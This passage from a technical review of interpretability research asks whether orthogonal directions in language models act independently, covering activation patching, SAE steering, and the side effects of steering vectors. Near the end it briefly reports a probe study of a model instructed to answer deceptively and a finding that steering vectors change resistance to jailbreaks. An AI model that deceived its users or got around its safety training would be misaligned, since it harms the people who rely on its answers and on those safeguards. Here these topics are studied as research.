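where a and γ are constants for each direction. In 52 cases γ was negative, meaning that the later direction worked against the earlier neurons, and in 16 it was positive. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between, with a median error of 9 percent of each direction's range. Beyond λ = −1 the responses levelled off. A linear formula like rᵀJv may thus be a fair guide within the range of normal activations, and a poor one for strong steering.

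γ tended to be larger in magnitude when the vector that the earlier neuron writes was closely aligned with the weights through which the later direction reads the stream, with a rank correlation of 0.73 across the four models. This alignment does not involve the angle between the vectors that the two components write, which is what comparing representation vectors would measure. The evidence is only suggestive, because the alignment also correlates with how much each direction contributes in the unedited model. Normalisation explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This is far below Rushing and Nanda's figure, perhaps because changing one or two neurons alters the stream's length less than removing a whole attention head does.

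### A neuron that reads both directions

Two directions can leave each other's readings alone and still not be causally independent. Suppose a neuron writes

ReLU(v·x + r·x − 3)

along a third direction, which later raises the score of some word.

| Reading along v | Reading along r | Neuron's output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 |

Raising the reading along v from 0 to 2 increases the output by 1 when the reading along r is 2, but has no effect when the reading along r is 0. So if both readings are 2 and someone deletes r, the reading along v stays at 2 but no longer affects the word. A researcher who monitored only the two readings would miss this change.

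### Attention as a second route

Because attention carries changes to later positions, J also has a part for each pair of an edited position and a later position. An attention head copies information from earlier positions in proportion to its attention weights. It can read v at one position and write along r at a later one, much like the neuron in the first table. A change along v can also alter the head's attention weights, and so change what information it copies.

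Suppose a head at the last position gives equal weight to two earlier tokens, whose readings along r are +1 and −1. It copies their average, 0. Adding enough of v to the first token to raise its attention score by 1.1 changes the weights to 0.75 and 0.25, so the head now copies 0.5 along r. This output changes even though neither token's reading along r has changed and the head copies nothing along v.

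*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) examines a task on which GPT-2 Small works in a similar way. Given a sentence in which Mary and John go to a store and John gives something to somebody, the model has to predict "Mary" as the recipient. Heads in layers 7 and 8 write a signal at the last position that indicates whether the repeated name came first or second. Later heads use this signal to attend to one of the names, and then copy it. Editing a direction that represents only word order can therefore change which name the model predicts.

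Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, measured how much of an edit's effect passes through attention weights. They used activation patching, running a model on one input while copying in part of its internal state from a run on another. In one experiment, Qwen2.5-0.5B judged a movie review, and they patched the state at the review's verb at layer 10. Copying the whole state moved the answer 9 percent as much as replacing the entire input did, but copying only the component along a single trained direction moved it 86 percent as much. When they held all later attention weights at their original values, nearly all of the extra effect disappeared.

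Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to push the answer as far as possible. Across 18,221 sites in six small models, holding the attention weights fixed removed 39 percent of these directions' total effect, but only 10 percent of the effect of copying whole states. Because the directions were trained this way, 39 percent is probably not typical of ordinary steering vectors.

### Directions that are normally dormant

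It seems odd that one component of a state can have a larger effect than the whole state. Makelov and colleagues had offered an explanation in 2023. A direction can combine a part that varies with the input but has no effect on the output, which they call causally disconnected, with a part that can affect the output but hardly varies, which they call dormant. They illustrate this with a network that simply returns its input:

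h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first coordinate is disconnected, the second is dormant, and the third carries the signal. Suppose the input is 1, so the state is (1, 0, 1), and we patch in values from a run with the input 5. Copying only the first coordinate gives (5, 0, 1), and the output is still 1. Copying only the second changes nothing, because it is 0 in both runs. But copying the component along the diagonal (1, 1, 0)/√2 adds (2, 2, 0) to the state and gives (3, 2, 1). The output is now 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5, although the third coordinate is still 1. Because the diagonal includes both of the first two coordinates, patching along it lets variation in the first change the second, even though they are orthogonal.

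Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern inside an MLP of GPT-2 Small, on the task with the two names. They measured the percentage by which a patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name over the other, so 100 percent means no preference remains.

| What they copied | Reduction in preference |
|---|---|
| The MLP's whole hidden layer | −8% |
| One trained direction in that layer | 46.7% |
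| The part of it that can affect the MLP's output | 13.5% |
| The part of it that cannot | 0% |

The MLP's hidden layer has 3,072 dimensions and its output only 768, so at least three quarters of the hidden space is disconnected from the output. The problem was much smaller in the residual stream. Patching along a trained direction there reduced the preference by 140.7 percent, and still reduced it by 127.5 percent after Makelov and colleagues removed the corresponding disconnected part. They conclude that patching the residual stream is less prone to this problem, which they call an illusion.

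Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard such cases as facts about how networks represent information. They apply the test in the last two rows of the table, which separates out the disconnected part, to the small network's third coordinate. That coordinate really carries the signal, but it keeps only 20 percent of its effect. By the same calculation, the suspect diagonal keeps 40 percent. If the remaining vectors are rescaled to length 1, both keep all of their effect, so the test can't distinguish the two directions in this network with or without rescaling. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial there, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the directions' roles.

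Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, because patching along the trained direction in the MLP changed the model's actual answer in only 4.2 percent of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that a component can matter even if patching it alone doesn't change the answer, because several components usually contribute to it.

Later work concentrated on whether an intervention depends on activity that never occurs naturally. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, showed that common methods, including adding a difference of means, often produce states outside the range of natural ones. This is harmless for many purposes if later layers ignore the difference. Grant and colleagues call it "pernicious" if it activates pathways that are otherwise silent. One of their examples is a small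 network with a neuron that computes

ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The neuron's output is 0 for all four natural states. One of these, (0, 0, 1, 0), belongs to class B. Adding the difference between the class averages to it gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the neuron's output to 0.5. The network's output switches to class A entirely because of this neuron, which does not contribute to recognising natural members of class A.

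In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) added hidden pathways to four language models to find out how often this happens. The basic unit computes ReLU(u·x − b), like the neuron that turned v into r, but b is higher than u·x on every test prompt, so the additions don't affect normal behaviour. They then trained directions to change which pronoun a model chose. The added pathways produced more than half of the effect in between 81 and 100 percent of the successful interventions, except when the interventions kept every neuron within its normal range.

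In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on neurons outside their normal range. In unmodified Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30 percent on a grammar task when Liu and Chen forced the new direction to be orthogonal to both a direction that already worked and the main directions of variation. A second, orthogonal direction that controls the same behaviour may therefore work through a route that the model doesn't normally use. These figures could be too low, because the check can miss cases where each neuron stays within its normal range but the combination is unnatural.

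Tanyel and Ayvaz trace much of the problem to how researchers train the directions. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of patching along each of a complete set of orthogonal directions add up to the effect of patching the whole state. Patching one direction can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole state only if patching others moves the output in the opposite direction. Suppose a new input changes the state along (1, 0) while the output depends only on (0, 1). Patching the whole state has no effect, but patching along (1, 1)/√2 gives +½ and patching along (1, −1)/√2 gives −½. Each patch has an effect only because it leaves out the other direction. When Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of patching the whole state rather than exceed it, most of the excess disappeared.

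### Checking independence at every layer

Wollschläger and colleagues propose a stricter condition than orthogonality, which they call representational independence. Two directions λ and μ meet it if, at every layer l,

cos(x⁽ˡ⁾, λ) = cos(x⁽ˡ⁾ with μ ablated, λ)

and the same holds with λ and μ exchanged. They repeat the ablation after every layer, so the x with μ ablated includes everything that earlier blocks did in response. When they removed one of two orthogonal directions for the same behaviour, the other became weaker in later layers, whichever of the two they removed. By penalising such changes while searching for a direction, they also found pairs that came close to meeting the condition.

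Orthogonal directions can fail this test even before any block has acted, because deleting one component shortens the vector and so changes its cosine with the other direction. For example, deleting the first component of (3, 4) raises the cosine with the second axis from 0.8 to 1.0. The effect is small when the deleted direction makes up little of the stream's length. It also strengthens the remaining direction, so it can't explain the weakening that Wollschläger and colleagues observed.

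The condition covers both orders, so it correctly rejects the pair in which v influences r but r doesn't influence v. However, it doesn't guarantee causal independence. Apart from the change in length, the neuron that reads both directions would pass, even though deleting r stops v from having any effect. The neuron with a threshold of 1 would also pass when v·x is 0.5, because ablation leaves it inactive, even though steering by 2 units would activate it.

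The cosine can also change without one feature affecting the other. The test uses the same λ at every layer, but a model may represent a feature along different directions at different layers. If later layers moved information about tense onto the direction that had represented sentiment, deleting tense in an early layer would change what the test measures along that direction later, even if the sentiment of the text stayed the same.

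## Do features that look separate stay separate when they are steered?

The tests in the previous section track changes along chosen directions inside the network, but people who steer a model usually care about concepts in its output, for example whether making a text more positive also changes its topic. Mueller and colleagues tested this for features learned by sparse autoencoders (SAEs). The features were well separated when judged by which sentences activated them, but steering one still tended to change several concepts.

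### Sentences with known concepts

The experiment uses the generated sentences introduced earlier, with more than 382,000 for training and 1,007 for testing. Each sentence is labeled for voice (active or passive), tense (present or past), sentiment (positive, neutral or negative) and domain (news, science, fantasy or other), which makes eleven possible values. In the main experiments, Mueller and colleagues varied the correlation between science and positive sentiment from 0 to 1. The test sentences have no built-in correlations, so a feature that responds to a mixture of science and positivity does worse on them.

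Mueller and colleagues kept the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, fixed and trained only the SAEs on the correlated sentences. They compared several designs. A ReLU SAE can activate any number of features at once, while a Top-K SAE keeps only the strongest few. SpADE activates features according to their distance from the model's vector. A sparse shift autoencoder (SSAE) learns from the differences between pairs of sentences. The SSAEs used the last layer, and the others used a middle layer. They also included public SAEs trained on ordinary text, and linear probes trained with the correct labels.

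### Scores based on correlation

The mean correlation coefficient measures how well single features track the labels. For each value, such as "past", one finds the feature whose activation correlates best with the label in the training data and measures its correlation on the test sentences. The score is the average over the concepts, with a maximum of 1. The probes scored much higher than any SAE, and the SSAEs scored highest among the methods that learn without labels. Scores fell for most methods, including the probes, once the training correlation between science and positive sentiment passed 0.5.

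To find out why the SAEs fell short of 1, Mueller and colleagues trained classifiers to predict each concept from all the features together, and recorded how much each feature mattered. They used this to measure disentanglement, which is high if each feature matters for only one concept, and completeness, which is high if each concept depends on only one feature. Suppose an SAE has four features. Two matter equally and only for tense, and the other two matter equally and only for sentiment. The SAE's disentanglement is 1, but its completeness is 0.5.

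The real SAEs showed the same pattern. Most features responded to one concept (high disentanglement), but each concept was spread over many features (low completeness). Simple classifiers could recover the concepts accurately, though adding features kept helping substantially until they had at least ten per concept. Mueller and colleagues therefore expected steering a feature to affect only its own concept. If steering failed, they thought it would be because a single feature was too weak to change that concept.

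### Steering one feature at a time

They took the feature that correlated best with each value, set it to five times its highest activation in the training data, and let the rest of the model run. Probes on the final layer then measured how much the log-odds of every value had changed. These changes form a matrix S, in which Sᵢⱼ is the change in concept j after steering the feature for concept i. Two scores summarise it:

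selectivity of feature i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sᵢⱼ|

independence of concept i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σⱼ |Sⱼᵢ|

Both sums leave out concept i and the other values of the same concept, because making a sentence more "past" has to make it less "present". Selectivity compares the intended change with everything else that the same feature changed. Independence compares it with the changes that other features caused in the same concept. A score of 1 means the intended change is only as large as all the unintended ones together, and the scores have no upper limit.

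Here is an invented example with three features:

| Steered feature | Change in "past" | Change in "positive" | Change in "science" | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past | 4 | 1 | 1 | 4/2 = 2 |
| Positive | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3/6 = 0.5 |
| Science | 1 | 5 | 6 | 6/6 = 1 |
| **Independence** | 4/4 = 1 | 3/6 = 0.5 | 6/4 = 1.5 | |

The past feature is fairly selective, but the positive feature also has a large effect on tense, so tense has an independence of only 1.

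The measured scores were mostly lower than these. The table gives averages, with the score for the best single feature or concept in brackets. "Correlation" is the correlation between science and positive sentiment in the SAE's training data.

| SAE | Correlation | Pythia independence | Pythia selectivity | Gemma independence | Gemma selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.1 | 0.32 (0.53) | 0.29 (0.38) | 0.24 (0.49) | 0.25 (0.36) |
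| ReLU | 0.9 | 0.30 (0.40) | 0.31 (0.41) | 0.23 (0.62) | 0.29 (0.52) |
| Top-K | 0.1 | 0.60 (0.86) | 0.84 (1.01) | 0.43 (0.65) | 0.45 (0.60) |
| Top-K | 0.9 | 0.49 (0.55) | 0.53 (0.76) | 0.76 (1.25) | 0.67 (0.85) |
| SSAE | 0.1 | 0.42 (0.65) | 0.29 (0.50) | 0.50 (1.67) | 0.37 (0.80) |
| SSAE | 0.9 | 0.37 (0.71) | 0.50 (1.29) | 0.72 (1.21) | 0.36 (0.83) |

Single features were strong enough to raise the intended concept when steered, but steering them also caused unintended changes. Correlated training data can't explain most of these changes, because selectivity was already low at a correlation of 0.1, and in four of the six comparisons it was higher at 0.9.

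These scores depend on the number of values measured. For a sentiment feature, the sum covers the eight values of voice, tense and domain. A selectivity of 0.25 means that the average unintended change is half as large as the intended one, and 0.84 means that it is about 15 percent as large. A shift in tense also counts twice, because "past" rises as "present" falls. With twenty concepts instead of four, the same features would probably get lower scores. The scores are therefore better for comparing SAEs within this experiment than for judging how harmful the side effects are.

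The probes may also be less reliable on steered states. On ordinary sentences, each probe was accurate on its own concept and at chance on the others. But steering at five times a feature's highest activation produces states far outside the range the probes were trained on, so some of the measured side effects could be probe errors rather than changes in what the model would write.

The samples of steered text show some spillover, at least in extreme cases. When Mueller and colleagues steered Gemma-2-2B towards science after the words "Once upon a time", it wrote about a girl with a rare genetic disorder. When they used an SAE trained on data where science and positive sentiment always occurred together, the model also described the girl as "brave".

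### Effects that add up

Mueller and colleagues then steered two features at once. They call the features disjoint if the joint effect on a concept equals the sum of the separate effects:

change from steering both = change from steering i + change from steering j

They tested this at strengths from 0.1 to 5 times the highest activation, with science and positive sentiment as the measured concepts. The sums predicted the joint changes almost perfectly, with an R² between 0.98 and 1.00 for every SAE in the table above. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for.)

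Features can be disjoint and still have many side effects because the two scores measure different things. Suppose the effects in the invented matrix add exactly. Steering the positive and science features together then changes the three concepts by 3 + 1, 3 + 5 and 3 + 6, so the features are perfectly disjoint even though each one changes all three concepts.

The formula for small changes from the previous section makes the same point. If J carries a change to the final layer and p is a probe there, steering along v and w together changes the probe's reading by

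pᵀJ(αv + βw) = α pᵀJv + β pᵀJw

The effects of steering with v and w add for any v and w, as long as J stays about the same. But steering with v is selective only if pᵀJv is close to zero for every concept that v isn't supposed to change.

Disjointness can also fail when single interventions have no side effects. For example, if both readings start at 0, the earlier neuron that reads both directions doesn't respond when 2 units are added along either direction alone, but it does respond when 2 units are added along both.

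Additive effects don't establish that features work in non-overlapping subspaces, although Mueller and colleagues interpret them as evidence of this. Two features with the same direction would have perfectly additive effects in a linear network, even though they overlap completely. High R² values are also compatible with small interactions. The steering strengths varied by a factor of 50, so strength alone probably accounts for much of the variation in the results.

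Whether effects add also depends on the scale used to measure them. Suppose two features each raise the log-odds of "positive" by 2, starting from a probability of 50 percent. If the log-odds add, each feature alone raises the probability to 88 percent and both together raise it to 98 percent. The joint gain is 48 percentage points, while the separate gains add up to 76, so the features are disjoint in log-odds but not in probability.

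Mueller and colleagues took the idea of the test from *Automated Discovery of Pairwise Interactions from Unstructured Data* (Xu, Jain and colleagues, 2024), a study of what happens to cells when researchers disable two genes. Xu and colleagues call two interventions disjoint if the changes they cause in the probability of each outcome add up, and separable if they act on no common hidden variable, in which case the changes in log-probability add up. The formula for language models uses log-odds, so despite its name it more closely resembles the check for separability.

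Additive effects are still useful because someone who has measured each feature's side effects can predict those of any pair without testing it. If the effects are also proportional to steering strength, one could cancel the side effects by combining features. In the invented matrix, combining 23 units of the positive feature with −15 of the past feature and −9 of the science feature changes "positive" by 9 and nothing else. But 3 units of the positive feature alone would change "positive" by the same amount, and real effects may not stay proportional at the much higher strengths that cancelling requires.

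### Does the experiment test orthogonality?

The work of Mueller and colleagues bears only indirectly on whether orthogonal features are independent, because they report no angles between features. They call features disentangled when each responds to one concept. In their discussion, they conjecture that SAEs optimised for orthogonal features may not be recovering independent mechanisms, but they don't test this. A test would need to compare the cosine between two features with the side effects of steering them, as Ong and colleagues did for steering vectors.

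Many of the features were probably close to orthogonal anyway. Gemma-2-2B's residual stream has 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Features for concepts as different as tense and domain may well be that close to orthogonal, but checking this would require their cosines.

Mueller and colleagues trained the SSAEs on the last layer, which is also where the probes read. No later block processes the steered activations, so the change in a probe's reading is the dot product of the probe's weights with the added vector. The effects of adding several vectors therefore sum, and the R² was 1.00 in every case. For the same reason, the unintended changes must come from direct overlap between the steering vector and the probes for other concepts. The low selectivity scores do not count against the idea that orthogonal directions are independent, because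 the steering vectors were not orthogonal to those probes.

For the ReLU and Top-K SAEs, which work at a middle layer, the side effects could come from direct overlap, later blocks, or both. The scores can't separate these sources. The experiment does show that a feature can respond to a single concept and still change several when someone steers it.

### Detecting a concept and controlling it

One possible explanation is that Mueller and colleagues steered the wrong features. They chose the features that correlated best with the labels, but a feature that detects a concept in the input does not necessarily make the model write about it. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, score these two roles separately. They use the logit lens to list the 20 tokens that each feature's direction promotes most. The input score is the fraction of the feature's top-activating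 tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they greatly amplify the feature while the model reads "In my experience," and record how likely the top-ranked token on the list becomes, lowering the score if its rank is low.

A feature in layer 8 activated on words like "primary" and had an input score of 0.82 but an output score near 0. Strong steering along it made the model repeat "school", as though the previous word had been "primary". A feature in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Its list contained forms of "hair", and moderate steering produced a fluent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

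Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from every layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero. The pattern was reversed in the last third, and features in between had low scores on both measures. A few features scored high on both.

Arad and colleagues then used the output score to choose features for AxBench, a benchmark that grades steered text on whether it contains the concept, reads fluently and follows the instructions. At layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the AxBench paper had reported a score of 0.191 for SAE steering, and keeping only features with an output score of at least 0.1 raised this to 0.546. Part of the gain didn't come from the selection, because Arad and colleagues got 0.293 when they repeated the experiment with all features. At layer 31, selection raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470.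 AxBench doesn't check whether steering changes unrelated concepts.

Mueller and colleagues repeated their experiment with features chosen by gradient attribution, which estimates how much each feature affects the final probe's reading. Steering these features had much larger effects, but selectivity and independence were slightly lower on average. One would expect this from a method that selects features for their large effects on one concept and ignores their effects on others.

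There is also a mathematical reason why researchers can't predict what an intervention will do from activations alone. Suppose h₂ is 0 for every natural text, and a network's output is either h₁ + 5h₂ or h₁ − 5h₂. Both versions give the same output on every natural text, so no statistic of activations and outputs on those texts can distinguish them, but steering along h₂ has opposite effects in the two versions. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves a general version of this result for interventions that move activations outside the range of variation in the data. In a language model, unlike in a pure statistics problem, researchers can also compute the gradient, which distinguishes the two cases.

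Guo and colleagues tested this by ablating single SAE features in four combinations of model and SAE. When an ablation had any effect, the gradient correctly predicted the effect's sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases. A linear probe fitted to the features' activations did so in only 17 to 35 percent, below the 50 percent expected from random guessing. One likely reason is that these probes use only the last token position, so they predict no change for a feature active only at earlier positions.

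A probe that reads a concept accurately may still align with features that hardly affect the model's answer. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe for truth in Gemma-2-9B when the model was instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked SAE features by the size of their dot product with the probe's weights, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features, though chance would give fewer than one.

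When Tiwari and colleagues ablated features that ranked high in both rankings, the answer changed on 13 to 27 percent of statements, depending on how many features they removed. Ablating equally large sets that ranked high only for the probe changed about 6 percent, and ablating random sets changed 1 percent. The gap narrowed when they ranked the features on one half of the data and tested on the other, to 12.2 percent for features high in both rankings and 8.5 percent for those high only for the probe. Part of the problem is that a dot product doesn't measure whether a feature is active. Ablating features chosen by both alignment and activation changed the answer on 17.6 percent of statements, compared with 6.1 percent for features chosen by alignment alone.

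*Representation Without Control* (2026) describes a similar gap in a Gemma model making choices about risk. A linear probe could detect whether an earlier gain or loss in the prompt was final, including on prompts unlike those used to find its direction. Steering along that direction did not reliably change the model's choices.

### Does the order of two interventions matter?

Some researchers test for independence by applying two interventions in both orders. Shi (2026) does this for moral judgments in *Rule vs. Consequence*. Each question in the study asks whether an action is acceptable and refers either to a rule or to the action's consequences. For each style of question, the correct answer is sometimes yes and sometimes no. Shi trained one probe to detect the style and another to detect the correct answer, then used the probes' weights as steering directions.

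Shi calls these directions orthogonal because the correlation between their readings is below 0.04 in absolute value in all three models tested. But uncorrelated readings don't imply a right angle, as the covariance example showed. The low correlation also follows from the design of the training set, which has 180 examples of each combination of style and answer. This makes the two labels uncorrelated, so any two probes that track them well will have nearly uncorrelated readings, whatever the angle between them.

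For the order test, Shi added one vector at layer 5 of Qwen2.5-7B and the other at layer 10, then swapped them. Over 30 questions, the swap changed the log-odds of "acceptable" by 0.719 on average, compared with 0.915 for 100 pairs of random directions. Shi concludes that order matters significantly less for these two directions than for random ones, and takes this as evidence of independent pathways in the model.

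The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Shi reports p < 0.0001, but about 8% of the random pairs were at least as commutative, which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.08. However, in a separate test, random directions generally moved the verdict less than half as much as the style direction did, so the small difference is probably not due to weak vectors.

The swap also measures something other than interaction. Let A₅ and A₁₀ be the effects of the style vector at the two layers, and B₅ and B₁₀ those of the answer vector. If the vectors don't interact at all, swapping them changes the verdict by

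(A₅ + B₁₀) − (B₅ + A₁₀) = (A₅ − A₁₀) − (B₅ − B₁₀)

With A₅ = 1, A₁₀ = 2 and B₅ = B₁₀ = 1, the difference is −1 only because the style vector has a larger effect at layer 10, even though neither vector influences the effect of the other. Two vectors that interact strongly could give a difference of zero if their interaction is the same in both orders. At a single layer, the test could not detect an interaction, because x + a + b equals x + b + a for any two vectors.

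Two interventions may change the same things even when their order makes no difference. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) illustrates its theory with an object that can move around a grid and change colour. Suppose two operations both move the object a step to the right, but one shifts its colour forward and the other shifts it back. Their order doesn't matter, yet both change position and colour. Higgins and colleagues also require each part of a disentangled representation to respond to only one kind of change, which is much closer to selectivity.

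Shi's steering results cover only the verdict, so we can't calculate selectivity from them. On rule-based questions where the correct answer was yes, the answer vector raised the log-odds of "acceptable" by 1.11, and the style vector raised them by 2.03. The style vector, which is for how the question is framed, thus affected the verdict more than the answer vector did. A test of selectivity would also need to measure style in the output, such as whether the model justifies its answer by appealing to rules or to consequences.

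## Does the angle between two steering directions predict their side effects?

Mueller and colleagues reported the side effects of steering but not the angles between features. Ong and colleagues measured both, for 67 behaviours in three language models. The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19 percent of the variation in side effects. In experiments on more closely related concepts, such as beauty and softness, the cosine predicted side effects much better.

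### Measuring each behaviour against all the others

The 67 behaviours include asking clarifying questions, writing secure code, showing empathy and refusing borderline requests. Ong and colleagues computed a steering direction for each one as a difference of means, using about 50 pairs of prompts that either encourage or suppress the behaviour. Steering a model along a behaviour's own direction changed that behaviour in 52 cases for Gemma-3-4B, 52 for Gemma-3-12B and 47 for Qwen2.5-7B. The other behaviours stayed in the study as possible side effects.

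They steered along each direction at five strengths, all low enough to keep the text coherent, and generated four replies to each of 96 prompts at each strength. The prompts covered six settings, such as coding, emotional support and borderline-harmful requests, because a behaviour like refusal can change only on prompts the model might refuse. Another language model then scored every reply on all 67 behaviours, mostly on a scale from 1 to 4.

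To find the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j, they fitted a line to the scores for j against the steering strength for each prompt. They then averaged the slopes over all prompts to get Mᵢⱼ, and multiplied by the width wᵢ of the range of strengths:

Δᵢⱼ = wᵢMᵢⱼ

This is the total change in the score for j as steering along i goes from its lowest to its highest strength. Filling in the whole matrix took about 128,000 replies per model.

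After correction for the number of comparisons, side effects were significant in 33 to 50 percent of cases, or about 22 to 33 for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points. The largest in Gemma-3-4B was 1.09 points, when steering towards clear explanations of policy made the model give far more unsolicited suggestions.

As a control, Ong and colleagues steered along random directions at 7.5 times the usual strength. This changed the scores by only about 0.007 points, although the control covered few cases. Random directions are nearly orthogonal to every behaviour's direction, but this result doesn't show that orthogonal steering directions are independent, because steering directions are not a random sample. Researchers keep them because the later layers respond strongly to them, and two such directions can be orthogonal and still affect the same behaviours.

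About 64 percent of the variation in the matrix of side effects followed a single pattern, in which the model either elaborated more, with extra examples and suggestions, or became terser. Reply length alone accounted for at most 19 percent of the effects.

The scores are only moderately well tested. A second AI judge ranked the replies in nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. But when one of the researchers rated 20 replies for each of 15 behaviours, agreement with the judge reached the study's threshold for only four behaviours.

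### Opposite effects in the two directions

Steering Gemma-3-4B towards thoroughness made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. One plausible reason is that a thorough answer includes the uncertain points, while an answer focused on uncertainty has less room for other content.

Among pairs of behaviours with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26 percent had opposite signs like this. Noise is an unlikely explanation, because when Ong and colleagues repeatedly split the prompts into random halves, 95 to 100 percent of these pairs kept both signs in both halves.

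If steering along direction A increases B but steering along direction B decreases A, the cosine between them can't predict both signs on its own, because it is the same in either order. Whitening the vectors first doesn't help, nor does using any other symmetric measure of similarity.

Steering along two orthogonal directions can produce side effects of opposite sign. Let the steering vectors be (1, 0) for thoroughness and (0, 1) for disclosing uncertainty, and suppose the later layers read thoroughness along (1, −0.2) and uncertainty along (0.3, 1). One unit of steering towards thoroughness then raises the uncertainty reading by 0.3, while one unit towards uncertainty lowers the thoroughness reading by 0.2. Each side effect is the dot product of one behaviour's steering vector with the other's reading vector. The cosine between the two steering vectors, which is zero here, doesn't determine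 these effects because it doesn't depend on the reading vectors.

Opposite signs are only part of the problem, though. In at least 74 percent of the pairs with effects both ways, the two effects had the same sign, so a symmetric measure could in principle have done well on most of these pairs.

### How much the cosine explains

Ong and colleagues tested how well the cosine between two steering directions predicts their side effects. They left out one behaviour at a time, fitted a line relating cosines to side effects for the remaining pairs, and used it to predict the side effects involving the omitted behaviour. Raw cosine explained 6 percent of the variation in side effects in Gemma-3-4B, 1 percent in Gemma-3-12B and 19 percent in Qwen2.5-7B.

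They also tried variants such as whitening the vectors or removing the component that all the steering directions share. The best variant for each model explained between 19 and 23 percent. Whitening worked best for the two Gemma models and raw cosine worked best for Qwen, so choosing the best variant required the measurements that the cosine was meant to replace.

Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, reached a similar conclusion using four models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal. Raj steered one behaviour and measured how much the model's preference shifted between two answers, one of which showed another behaviour. The cosine between the two behaviours' steering directions was a significant but modest predictor of this shift.

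The angle between two steering directions does not measure how easily each behaviour changes, and some behaviours shift under almost any steering. Ong and colleagues found that which behaviour they measured, taken alone, explained 34 to 49 percent of the variation in the size of side effects, while which behaviour they steered explained only 5 to 15 percent.

The evidence on refusal is contradictory. In the refusal check described at the start of the report, Ong and colleagues found correlations of −0.22 to −0.11 between cosine and effect. The upper ends of the confidence intervals ranged from 0.06 to 0.19, which rules out even a moderate positive correlation. But *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that overlap with the refusal direction did predict how steering changed a model's resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around its safety training.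 Removing the overlap consistently reduced the change. Ong and colleagues did not test jailbreaks, which may explain part of the disagreement but not all of it, because the other study found the same relationship for refusals of harmless requests.

### Carrying a direction forward

The alternative that Ong and colleagues propose is close to the earlier formula rᵀJv, with J replaced by an estimate from unsteered text. They recorded the residual stream during 1,288 to 2,039 ordinary replies, both at the steering layer and four or five layers later. From these recordings, they fitted a matrix W that predicts the later vector from the earlier one. They also trained a probe rⱼ at the later layer to predict the judge's score for each behaviour. The forecast is then

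M̂ᵢⱼ = rⱼ · Wvᵢ

Here W carries the steering direction forward, and the probe measures the result. The forecast for the reverse effect is rᵢ · Wvⱼ, which uses a different probe and a different steering direction, so the two forecasts can have opposite signs. The method can also forecast side effects on behaviours that nobody has managed to steer, because the measured behaviour needs only a probe.

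The table compares methods for predicting the side effects of a newly steered behaviour. Each figure is the average rank correlation between predicted and measured side effects, for behaviours with reasonably accurate probes.

| Method | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | 0.145 | 0.135 | 0.282 |
| Whitened cosine | 0.244 | 0.274 | 0.248 |
| Probe without W | 0.288 | 0.338 | 0.248 |
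| Probe with W | 0.354 | 0.393 | 0.352 |
| Copy from the most similar direction already tested | 0.466 | 0.518 | 0.523 |

Carrying the direction forward predicts side effects better than the cosine does in all three models, but the correlations are modest. Most of the remaining error comes from the probes. When Ong and colleagues replaced Wvᵢ with the change they recorded during steering, the correlation rose in Gemma-3-12B and fell slightly in the other two models. When they also refitted the reading vectors to the measured side effects of other behaviours, the correlation reached 0.65 to 0.70. A probe that recognises a behaviour in ordinary text often predicts the effects of steering poorly, as earlier experiments on detection and control also found.

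They then looked at the tenth of cases with the largest predicted effects. The forecast had the right sign in 68 to 78 percent of them, compared with 50 to 58 percent for always guessing the more common sign. Raw cosine did almost as well on its own top tenth, with 66 to 75 percent, and the difference between the two methods was not statistically significant. Both methods miss many of the largest measured effects. The top tenth by forecast contained only 18 to 23 percent of them, so a low forecast is weak evidence that a side effect will be small.

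The most accurate method in the table also uses the cosine, but to find the already tested behaviour whose steering direction is most similar to the new one. It then predicts that the new direction will have the same side effects as those measured for that behaviour. If v and w are almost the same vector, Jv and Jw will usually be similar too, whatever the later layers do. A high cosine therefore suggests that two steering vectors will have similar effects on other behaviours, but a low cosine doesn't suggest that steering with one will leave the other's behaviour unchanged.

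### Where the cosine works

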